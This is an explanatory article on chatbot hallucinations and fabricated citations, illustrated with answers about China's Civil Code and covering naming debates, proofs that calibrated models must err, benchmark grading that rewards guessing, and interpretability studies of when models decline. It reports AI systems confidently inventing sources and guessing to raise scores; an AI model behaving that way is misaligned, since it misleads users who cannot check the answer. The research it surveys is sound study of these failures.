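# Fabricated and confidently wrong chatbot answers on subjects the user does not know

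## What a fabricated answer is and what forms it takes

Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions fluently, but some of what they say is false. Questions about legislation show the problem clearly, because anyone can compare the answer with the text of the law. Suppose a woman in China who has never read the country's Civil Code asks a chatbot which article covers the debts she and her husband ran up during their marriage. The chatbot names Article 1062, says it governs joint marital debts, and explains at length who has to pay. Article 1062 exists, but it covers joint marital property. An answer that cited Article 1300 would read just as well, although the code has only 1,260 articles. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists both errors in its catalogue of the ways AI systems go wrong about Chinese law.

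### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that calculates how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. It picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. As Pantsar and Fabry explain in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (2024), it does not always pick the most probable token, because some randomness makes the prose more varied. After the words "Article 1062 of the Civil Code governs joint marital", both "property" and "debts" are natural continuations. The same calculation can produce the true sentence or the false one, and it does not check either against the Civil Code.

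The probabilities come from training. In pre-training, developers run the model over a very large collection of text and adjust its internal numbers, the parameters, to make it better at predicting what comes next. In post-training, they adjust it further, partly with human feedback on its answers, so that it behaves as an assistant. According to Pantsar and Fabry, this stage aims for coherent language, factual accuracy and the avoidance of harmful content. They think a chatbot is bound to make some factual mistakes, because pre-training uses so much text and the resources for correction are so limited. They expect mistakes where a piece of content fits badly with more general patterns. The number of an obscure article is an example of such content, and training leads a model to guess at it for statistical reasons.

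A model that uses only what training left in its parameters is answering from memory, which researchers call "closed-book" answering. "Memory" is a loose term, because the model has no copy of the code in which to look up Article 1062. Many chatbots can also use retrieval, in which software searches for documents and passes them to the model before it answers, or the user can paste in the law. In both cases the document's wording becomes part of the text the model continues, which helps, but the document may be the wrong one. In *New sources of inaccuracy*, Shao (2025) describes how in February 2025 Google's AI Overview, which writes answers above the search results, cited as fact an April Fool's satire about microscopic bees powering computers.

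### Hallucination, fabrication and abstention

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. A fabrication is a hallucination that invents a source, provision, quotation or event, or gives a real source content it does not have. A chatbot that gives the time limit for a civil appeal in China as ten days, when it is fifteen, has hallucinated. If it also cites Article 1300 of the Civil Code, which does not exist, as the source of this limit, the answer contains a fabrication too. An abstention is a response given in place of an answer, such as "I do not know" or "the code has no such article".

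Published figures depend on whether abstentions count as failures. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured* that only a confident error should be called a hallucination, because a flat assertion, unlike "I am not sure, but maybe", gives the reader no cue to check it. They reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, 23 of them agreed, but only four said their own work did so. The survey is small, but the mismatch is hard to dismiss. A hallucination rate, the share of responses that contain hallucinations, is therefore hard to interpret unless the study states which responses it counted and what total it divided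 by.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Of the claims a well-calibrated model makes with 80% confidence, 80% are right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* compares this to weather forecasting, where rain should follow 30% of the forecasts that give a 30% chance of rain. A model can be well calibrated without knowing much. If it got half of its answers about appeal periods right and gave 50% confidence for each, it would be perfectly calibrated, and its user would know to look the period up. The user is worse off if the same model words every answer as if it were certain.

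None of this is lying in the ordinary sense, which requires believing that a statement is false and wanting someone else to accept it. Shao treats AI hallucinations as a distinct form of misinformation because the system has neither an intent to deceive nor the awareness to recognise a falsehood. The damage can be the same. Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares, and the customer took the airline to a tribunal. Asking what a source stands to gain is useful with advertisers and politicians, but it is little help against an error that nobody wanted. Some researchers do use "lies" in a narrower sense. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a 2024 paper in *Nature*, reserves the word for false output in pursuit of a reward and distinguishes those cases from the errors it studies.

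### The dispute over names

The usual word for a fabricated answer is "hallucination", but many researchers dislike it. In psychology it means a perception without a stimulus, and a language model perceives nothing. Some prefer "confabulation", a clinical term for false accounts that fill a gap in memory without intent to deceive. *Confabulation* (2024) lists the reasons: the term does not imply sensory experience or consciousness, it is more considerate of people with mental illness, and it signals the absence of malice. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation*, also argue that a more precise metaphor helps researchers and the public share a better understanding of the technology. According to *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist*, people and models resemble each other in their observable behaviour, since both fill gaps, but the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally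 different.

A group at the University of Glasgow proposed the word "bullshit" instead of "hallucination", using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to whether it is true. Their Scientific American article, *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, argues that the choice of word shapes how the public understands the technology, and that "hallucination" hides the indifference. On this view a chatbot is bullshitting even when its output is correct, which may be a fair description of the process but makes the word useless for counting errors. *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, a reply in Times Higher Education, objects that the label rests on a misunderstanding of both the technology and Frankfurt, whose project was a moral one.

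Pantsar and Fabry reject all three words. They argue that "hallucination" is the wrong word because scholars do not agree on what human hallucinations are, chatbots have no conscious perception, and writing a sentence is an action, so it should not be compared to a disorder of perception. They also argue that the meanings of "confabulation" vary just as much, and that the sense involving memory presupposes a personal past, which a chatbot lacks. They ask what anyone would lose by giving up all mental metaphors for chatbot mistakes.

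Another drawback of "confabulation" is that researchers use it to mean different things. The *Nature* paper applies it to answers that are wrong and arbitrary, because they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. Kim and colleagues use the word for nearly the opposite case. They ask a question again in other wordings (about ten are enough for stable results) and under other settings. They call the original error a "semantic illusion" if any attempt produces the correct answer, and a confabulation if every attempt produces a confident wrong answer. By their test, the sotorasib error would be a semantic illusion. The distinction is useful because repeating a question can expose an answer that varies but not one that stays the same.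 Kim and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which about 40% of researchers preferred the term "fabrication", which, as defined above, does not imply intent.

### Forms of error in answers about law

Zhou and colleagues use LexAgentHallu, a collection of 3,414 questions on Chinese law, to test legal agents, which are language models that can call tools such as a statute search. They distinguish 27 kinds of error. The four that concern the authority an answer cites matter most to a person who has not read the law.

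The clearest form of fabricated answer is an invented source. If a chatbot cites an invented Article 1300 of the Civil Code, anyone who looks it up will find that it doesn't exist. The agents in these tests can check with a tool that returns the exact text of a given article, and a person can check an official copy of the code. It is somewhat harder to show that a court decision is invented, because a search that finds nothing may only mean that the database is incomplete.

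Looking up the article number helps much less when the source is real but the answer misdescribes it. Article 1062 exists, so someone who checks only that will be wrongly reassured. Reading the article reveals the error, though sometimes this takes close reading. One answer in the catalogue quotes the rule that "a loan contract is formed when the lender provides the loan" but omits the words "between natural persons". A text search would find the quoted words in the statute, but the rule as quoted is wrong for a loan from a bank.

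Another kind of error is citing the right law and article but the wrong paragraph, such as Article 142, Paragraph 2, for something stated in Paragraph 1. The mistake may be harmless, or it may send the reader to a different rule. The reader can tell which only by comparing the wording of the two paragraphs.

An answer can also mistake the rank or territory of a law. Zhou and colleagues give the examples of a local regulation invoked to override a higher statute and an administrative regulation treated as a "law". In such cases, the cited text may exist and say exactly what the answer claims. Looking it up will usually show who issued it and where it applies, but the reader must also know which of two conflicting texts prevails, and may not suspect that a second one exists.

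Two more forms have no category of their own in the scheme, and the first is the outdated answer. Among errors about deadlines, Zhou and colleagues list an answer that gives the general limitation period for civil claims as two years instead of three. Two years was the rule in China until a reform of 2017, so a model could have picked it up from older texts that were accurate when written. A reader who checks the answer against the same old text will miss the error. The check only works against the wording that was legally in force on the date in question. Outdated answers also occur outside law. In WAMC's *UMass researcher, colleagues tackle AI-produced election misinformation in new study*, Heesoo Jang discusses answers that ChatGPT gave on 25 October 2024, some of which still had Joe Biden in the presidential race months after he had left it.

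The other is accepting a false premise, which is an untrue assumption built into the question. People do this too. Kim and colleagues cite a classic example from psychology in which people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark readily answer "two", though they know that it was Noah. A legal example is a user asking what Article 1300 of the Civil Code requires of landlords. A chatbot that lists landlords' duties has accepted the premise, when it should have said that there is no such article. The user can discover this error by looking up the article. If the question is about a repealed article, a lookup may not reveal the error, because the article did exist and old copies are easy to find, so the user also has to check the date of repeal.

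An answer can reach the correct conclusion and still contain these errors. Zhou and colleagues selected the fixed-answer questions in LexAgentHallu for difficulty, and on those questions an average of 68% of the runs that ended in the right answer contained at least one error of legal substance. A user who confirms only the conclusion can therefore repeat a false citation.

### Documentation and the user's own knowledge

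How often a chatbot's answer is wrong depends partly on how well documented the topic is, meaning how often it appears in the text on which developers train models. Shao reports that chatbots are more reliable where training data are extensive and experts agree. He cites a study in which 0.6% of academic references were hallucinated on scientific topics with broad consensus, though he calls such evidence episodic. The user's knowledge of the topic separately affects whether anyone notices the error. Pantsar and Fabry quote Heersmink and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that a hallucination is "impossible to detect if one isn't already knowledgeable on the topic". That is too strong for the Article 1300 answer, which anyone can refute by checking the last page of the code. It is about right for the Article 1062 answer if the user does not open the text.

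China's Civil Code is one of the most discussed statutes in the country, while hardly anyone has written about some towns' parking bylaws. A chatbot is therefore more likely to give a correct answer to a foreigner who knows nothing about the Code than to a town clerk who knows such a bylaw by heart, but the clerk will catch a mistake at once. A newcomer to the town who asks about the same bylaw is as likely as the clerk to get a wrong answer and doesn't know enough to recognize it.

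People who confuse the two facts also draw the wrong lesson from testing a chatbot. A lawyer who finds one reliable on the statutes she uses every day has learned how it does on equally prominent statutes, but very little about how it will do on the obscure regulation she needs to ask about next month. She won't know that regulation well enough to judge the answer.

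## Why training leads a model to guess at rarely recorded facts

A little-known regulation may appear in a model's training text only once, or not at all. Removing the web's many errors from that text would not prevent wrong answers about the regulation. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that under certain assumptions pre-training produces false statements even when every training document is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the proof to models that receive a question and may answer "I don't know". They also proposed an explanation for why so much guessing survives post-training. Three of that paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

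### Facts that follow no pattern

Some facts follow from rules. A model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is smaller than 120,523 without having seen that comparison. Kalai and Vempala's proof covers arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Their example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. The number of the article on joint marital debts is nearly as arbitrary, since the drafters could have numbered the code differently.

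In their proof, Kalai and Vempala assume that the world does not change and that each training document is true and contains at most one arbitrary fact. Real training text is harder to learn from, so real models should make more errors than the proof requires. Kalai and Vempala also assume that plausible falsehoods far outnumber facts. This is reasonable for citations, because anyone can combine real-sounding authors and titles into many more references than exist.

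The most important assumption is that, after training, all statements missing from the training text seem equally likely to be true. This assumption fails when the facts follow a pattern. For example, if a man eats the same lunch in the same place every day, a model can learn the habit and guess correctly about a day it has no record of.

Finally, they assume that the model is calibrated, in a sense adapted to generated text. If it generates each statement in a group once per million documents, those statements should average one appearance each per million documents of ordinary text.

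Under these assumptions, a model must make errors. Some true facts are missing from the training text but occur in other text from the same source, so a calibrated model must assign some probability to statements that are not in the training text. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, so it spreads that probability over all of them, and almost all are false. The model therefore generates falsehoods about as often as new text from that source would contain a fact missing from the training text.

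A method that goes back to Alan Turing, and that I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates how common the missing facts are. If one record is removed at random from a collection, the remaining records will lack its fact only if that fact appeared just once. The share of records whose fact appears once therefore indicates how often the next record would contain a new fact. Kalai and Vempala show that the hallucination rate, here the share of generated statements that are false, is at least roughly this share, minus an allowance for miscalibration and some terms that are usually small. If half of all posts about people's lunches record a fact that appears nowhere else, about half of the lunch posts a calibrated model generates will be false.

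Kalai and Vempala's result does not explain why models invent references to published articles. An article usually appears in many bibliographies and indexes, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent such references. They suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. There should also be no statistical reason for a model to invent the title of a national statute. But the wording of one subsection of a town bylaw may be recorded only once, so the argument can apply to it. Kalai and Vempala mention the notes of public meetings as text that contains facts recorded nowhere else. Developers also remove duplicate documents before training, which can leave only one record of a fact that had several.

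### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues reach a similar result by comparing the task of generating a true statement with a task they call Is-It-Valid, which is to label a given statement valid or an error. Half of the statements to be labeled come from the training distribution, the source from which the training text is sampled, all of which are valid. The other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this labeling because it assigns a probability to every statement. If the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the model labels the statement valid. Otherwise, it labels the statement an error.

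They prove that the two error rates are related as follows:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the model's misclassification rate in the Is-It-Valid test.
- V is the set of plausible statements that are valid, E is the set of plausible statements that are errors, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in them.
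- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. δ is the difference between how often the model generates one of them and how often one of them occurs in the training distribution.

The factor of 2 comes from how the test is built. False statements make up half the test and there are |E| of them, so misclassifying one adds 1/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate. A false statement is misclassified when the model's probability of generating it is above the cutoff of 1/|E|, so it adds more than twice as much to the rate at which the model generates errors.

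The model can also err by rating valid statements too low. Suppose the valid statements at or below the cutoff make up 10% of the training distribution, and so 5% of the test. About 10% of a calibrated model's output will then also fall at or below the cutoff. Valid statements can account for very little of that output, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E| and there are only |V| of them. The rest must be errors, so the generation error rate is again about twice the misclassification rate.

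The bound for questions and answers has the same form, except that |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any question. "I don't know" counts as a valid response.

This approach is useful because researchers already understand why classifiers fail. Sometimes there is a pattern but the model is too poor to capture it. For example, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", although there is only one. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and answered correctly. A better model can fix that kind of error, but it cannot recover a birthday or an article number that follows no pattern and is missing from its training text.

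### The singleton rate

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues turn the bound into one that uses a count. They call a question a singleton if the training data answer it exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E_c is the set of wrong answers to question c, min|E_c| is the size of the smallest such set, and ln is the natural logarithm. The term δ measures miscalibration as before, with 1/min|E_c| as the cutoff.

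The singleton rate appears in the formula because some questions are never answered in the training data. By Turing's estimate, the probability of getting such a question is about sr. Nothing the model has learned can depend on the correct answers to these questions, so it does no better on them in the Is-It-Valid test than a coin toss. Its misclassification rate is therefore at least about sr/2, and doubling that gives sr.

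The paper uses birthdays as its example. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents and large models rarely get it wrong, but an ordinary person's may appear only in an obituary. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the researchers expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong immediately after pre-training.

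The exact formula gives a slightly lower figure. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the second term subtracts about half a percentage point. With 100 million training examples, the third term subtracts about 1.5 points. For a perfectly calibrated model, where δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18%. With one million examples, it drops to about 8%. With 10,000, the third term alone subtracts about 90 points, so the formula no longer guarantees any errors.

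Suppose an obscure statute, the invented Harbour Moorings Act, has 400 sections, each on a different subject, and people ask a chatbot questions such as "Which section covers abandoned boats?" The training text contains 200 statements that link a subject to its section. Eighty of them are the only record of their section, and the other 120 repeat ten well-known sections, so the singleton rate is 80/200, or 40%. That is a reasonable estimate of how often a calibrated model would give the wrong section, provided that people ask about the sections in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. However, 200 statements are far too few for the formula to guarantee that rate. If the training text had 100 million such statements about many statutes of 400 sections each, with the same singleton rate, the formula would guarantee an error rate of at least about 38%.

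A user who asks about one of the 310 sections that the training text never mentions is much worse off, because a random guess would be right only one time in 400. In practice a model would do better, because drafters often put definitions near the beginning of an act and penalties near the end. When the model can use this pattern, the bound is too pessimistic. Its guess may still be a few sections off, and such an error is harder to notice than a wild one.

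Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model need not do much worse than the singleton rate. Their example memorises every answer in the training data. It has no memorised answer to the remaining questions, but it outputs "I don't know" only as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks an answer at random. People who write about an act usually have it in front of them, and those who don't know a section number rarely publish a page saying so. A model that imitates them will therefore rarely abstain.

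### Why post-training may keep the guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it has no basis for an answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to do so because of benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one. Even a guess at a section number with a one-in-400 chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining.

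Kalai and colleagues imagine two models that know the same things. One abstains whenever it is unsure, while the other guesses and gets a higher score. They checked ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA for science and SWE-bench for programming, and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions may place an abstention below a passable answer that contains hallucinations. Special hallucination tests already exist, but they think adding more will achieve little while the main tests reward guessing.

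Their remedy is to change the main tests. Each question would state a confidence threshold t. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, which does not fit its own formula.) Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right about an article number. If it answers, it earns 0.6 points on average for the times it is right and loses 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for the times it is wrong, a net loss of 0.6, so it should abstain. With an 80% chance it gains 0.8 and loses 0.6, so it should answer. At exactly 75% the two choices are worth the same.

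Some human exams have penalized wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the confidence threshold for answering, because otherwise the size of a hidden penalty would determine whether a cautious model or one that guesses more often scores higher. A model given the threshold can adjust how readily it answers.

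This part of the paper's argument is weaker than the proof. The arithmetic is correct, but it describes a test-taker who cares only about the expected score. Developers also train models on human ratings and have commercial reasons to avoid embarrassing errors. The paper contains no experiment testing how much benchmark scores shape post-training.

### Testing the assumptions

A model can avoid errors without contradicting the proof if it gives up calibration. For example, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything never makes an error. If abstentions make up 1% of the training distribution and 100% of the model's output, the miscalibration term δ is 0.99. The singleton rate cannot be much above 0.99 either, since abstentions don't count as answers, so the lower bound on the model's error rate is about zero or below. Kalai and colleagues also describe a more useful example, a program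 with a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, which abstains on everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been pre-trained but not post-trained.

Pre-training gives good reason to expect base models to be calibrated, because it penalises a model for giving low probability to text that occurs. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the cutoff, scaling those probabilities down or up would reduce the penalty, so training tends to remove the discrepancy. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that the GPT-4 base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice exam, and that the match was worse after post-training.

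Poor calibration alone does not prevent hallucination, however. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) found that the simplest property that makes hallucination unavoidable in Kalai and Vempala's original setting is innovation, the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. Calibration leads to innovation when enough facts are missing from the training text, but a badly calibrated model can innovate too, and will then very probably hallucinate. They also show that more training data cannot by itself eliminate hallucination in a model that innovates. The always-abstaining model avoids hallucination if "I don't know" is in its training data, because it then never says anything new.

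This setting defines truth oddly, though. A statement counts as a fact if the source of the training text could have produced it, even if the training text lacks it. Any other statement counts as a hallucination. For a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, that includes a correct statement that appears nowhere in Wikipedia. A chatbot that never went beyond its source in this way would be of little use to someone who wants a section of a law applied to her own lease. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that the setting is a simplification and leaves out the user's question.

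Search would not remove the need to change the scoring, as Kalai and colleagues point out, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful. But a penalty for wrong answers works only if the model can distinguish a weak guess from a sound answer. Models have internal signals that partly separate the two, but a model that gives a wrong article number a probability of 97% will answer even when the threshold is 75% and the penalty is 3 points. It therefore matters whether post-training produces such errors.

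### Post-training and confident errors

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five openly available base models with their post-trained versions. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model answered 22,267 short questions from memory, such as who directed a certain film. Of these, 12,509 came from PopQA, which was generated from the Wikidata database, and the rest came from TriviaQA. The researchers measured a model's confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and counted a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.95 or more as a confident error. Two annotators checked 500 of these errors and confirmed that 493 were false.

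| Model pair | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Share of confident answers that were wrong, base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% → 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% → 23% |

The first two columns of figures are the researchers' counts, and the last is calculated from their counts of confident right and wrong answers. By these figures, confident errors increased 10 to 35 times. The base models also got about half the questions wrong, but they nearly always assigned those answers a low probability, which made the errors detectable. In PopQA, confident errors were most common for subjects of medium to low popularity.

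The exact multiples are unreliable because the preprint's tables are inconsistent. For Qwen3-8B, confident errors increase 35-fold in the main results but 10-fold in the breakdown by question set. Accuracy after post-training falls by about 8 to 11 percentage points in the main results but rises in the breakdown. Confident errors increase many times over in both. The study also measured confidence by token probabilities, which users don't normally see, rather than by how certain the answer sounds.

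Post-trained models normally receive questions in a special chat format, so the researchers checked whether the format caused the difference. They gave three post-trained models the question as plain text. The models made fewer confident errors, but still 4 to 14 times as many as the base models, so most of the difference seems to come from post-training.

They then followed Tülu 3, a post-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B whose developers published a copy after each training stage. The base model made 63 confident errors. The count rose to 258 after the model was trained to imitate example answers, and to 621 after direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. It reached 852 after a final stage that rewarded answers according to an automatic right-or-wrong check. The last increase fits what Kalai and colleagues say about grading, but the study had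 no comparison stage that gave credit for abstaining. Confident correct answers also rose, from 6% of questions to 25%, so training had made the model more confident generally, but confident errors grew faster.

Huang and colleagues mainly blame the preference stage. Its training objective always rewards a wider gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, even when the model lacks the knowledge to choose between them. They tried capping the gap, with a lower cap when the model was uncertain to begin with. After eight passes through the training data, Mistral-7B made 1,559 confident errors with the cap and 2,409 without it. After one pass, the counts were much closer, at 1,591 and 1,630.

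Asking again often does not expose these errors. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to each question behind a confident error, the same false name kept coming back for 68% of the errors. Telling the models to be careful had mixed results. An instruction to answer "I do not know" unless completely confident removed 75% of the confident errors in a sample from Qwen3-8B, but also about a third of its confident correct answers. For Mistral-7B, the same instruction removed only 8% of the errors. These tests changed only the prompt. Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scores that developers train their models to improve.

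## How a model comes to answer when it should say it does not know

Chatbots do sometimes abstain, even though most benchmarks reward guessing. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue. It wrote "Pickleball". When they asked for Batkin's sport in a chat, the model apologised and said it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name. They attribute the difference to post-training. When a chatbot fabricates an answer about a law, this tendency to decline has failed. Whether it fails depends partly on whether the model recognises the name in the question and partly on how the user words the question.

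### Recognising a name

Each layer of a language model represents every token of text as a long list of numbers. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues searched these numbers for signs that a model recognises the subject of a question. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the Wikidata database and tested whether Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, could supply facts about them. They called a subject known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out the rest.

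They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each list of numbers as a sum of a few patterns from a large set. Across players, films, cities and songs, some patterns were active almost only on known subjects and others almost only on unknown ones. One pattern responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers found similar patterns in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

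To find out whether the patterns affect answers, they asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown subjects and changed its internal numbers as it processed them:

x_new = x + α · d

Here x is the list of numbers for a token, d is the pattern the researchers added and α sets how strongly they added it. The model declined almost every question when they added the pattern for unknown subjects, and declined slightly less often than usual when they added the pattern for known subjects. The unaltered model declined a question about Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player, but it made up an answer when the researchers added the "known" pattern.

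The additions were about twice as large as the original numbers, and the effects were weaker in the bigger Gemma model and in Llama. The experiment shows that these patterns can control whether a model declines, but they may not be the only control in normal use. Ferrando and colleagues found them with a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model, which had not yet been taught to decline. The model apparently develops a signal of recognition in pre-training, then learns in post-training to use it when deciding whether to decline.

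### Declining by default

Lindsey and colleagues traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found a group of patterns, which they label "can't answer", that seem to be active for any question in a chat. An unfamiliar name strengthens them. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, patterns for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". Nothing suppresses the group when the model is asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially activated the "known" patterns, the model named a seemingly random sport for him, sometimes chess.

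On this account, the model declines to answer unless recognition prevents it. The evidence is incomplete, though. Activating the patterns for unknown names did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the changes had to be large to have an effect. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases to publish.

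### From a familiar name to an invented detail

In one of those cases, the model fabricated an answer without any interference from the researchers. When they asked it to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors, the model answered that it could not confidently name a paper. For Karpathy, some of the "known" patterns were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined that question too. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes such errors as misfires, which can occur when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person.

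The same steps could explain why a model would list landlords' duties under the non-existent Article 1300 of China's Civil Code, though this is an extrapolation, because the traced examples concern people. The words "Civil Code" are very common in legal text, so they would activate patterns for a known subject. Those patterns would suppress the "can't answer" patterns, even though the model has no information about an Article 1300. Once the model started answering, it would generate the kind of text that usually follows a question about landlords. The "can't answer" patterns are also active when Claude corrects a user's premise, so suppressing them may make it less likely to object that the article does not exist.

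A model may also produce plausible details more easily for some kinds of question than for others. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tests this with invented subjects and 15 relations. A relation links a subject to one of its attributes, and it is linear if roughly the same simple calculation leads from any subject to its attribute. The hypothesis is that this calculation gives a plausible value even for a subject the model has never encountered, which hides the gap in its knowledge. In the tests, the false values were more often of the right kind when the relation was more linear.

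A statute's name may be far better documented than its individual sections. If recognizing the name is what keeps the model from declining to answer, the model may be more likely to invent an answer about an obscure schedule of a famous tax code than about an act it has never encountered.

### Familiarity without reliability

A model can have a nearly perfect recognition signal and still hardly ever decline to answer. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four versions of the Polish model Bielik, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, on famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 names of each kind in each group. A simple classifier that read the models' internal numbers separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen famous name higher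 than a randomly chosen invented one, so 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

The signal was already this strong in the smallest model, but that model did not answer fully correctly in all five attempts for any of the 42 famous athletes. The largest model did so for 19. Under a more lenient standard, which allowed omissions and answers cut short by the length limit, the counts were 6 for the smallest model and 33 for the largest. Typically, a model that made an error identified the person correctly but added an invented achievement, such as a world-championship title for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

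Brzezinka counted two refusals and one hedged answer among 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of which concerned obscure or invented people. The wording of his question, "Who is X? Answer in one sentence", may have discouraged abstention, and the models were small. But a model whose internal state differed clearly between a champion and an invented name still described both. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures how well models recognise people and projects, found that some models often declined to answer about unfamiliar names, while others never did and always wrote a confident-looking biography.

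Developers could make a model decline to answer whenever its familiarity signal is weak. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that the model would also decline more questions about real but rarely documented subjects. Someone who asked about a town's parking bylaw would get fewer fabrications but also fewer correct answers. The rule would prevent few invented details about famous statutes, because the signal for them is strong.

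### Two kinds of hallucination

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that a model's internal state mainly reflects whether it is recalling something about the subject, and is a poor indicator of whether what it recalls is true. They had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 statements based on facts in Wikidata. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the statement and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed.

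If the change was large, the answer had depended on the subject, and they called it an associated hallucination. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". If the change was small, they called the answer an unassociated hallucination. A model with no information about a Brenda Johnston may give her birthplace as "Portland" only because a city should come next. The cutoff between large and small was the average change for correct answers, which is a convention, since many correct answers must fall below it.

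LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 7,381 unassociated hallucinations and 1,406 associated ones. The proportions varied greatly with the subject's popularity, which the researchers estimated from monthly views of its Wikipedia page and divided into three bands:

| Popularity of subject | Correct | Unassociated hallucination | Associated hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest band | 5% | 94% | 1% |
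| Highest band | 52% | 34% | 14% |

The model answered wrongly 48% of the time on popular subjects and 95% of the time on unpopular ones. But associated hallucinations made up about 29% of the errors on popular subjects and only about 1% of those on unpopular ones. Checks of the model's internal state tend to miss these hallucinations. A classifier that used the internal state at the last token separated unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but managed only 0.69 for associated ones. The probability the model gave to its answer had an AUROC of 0.86 for unassociated hallucinations and 0.49 for associated ones, which is no better than chance.

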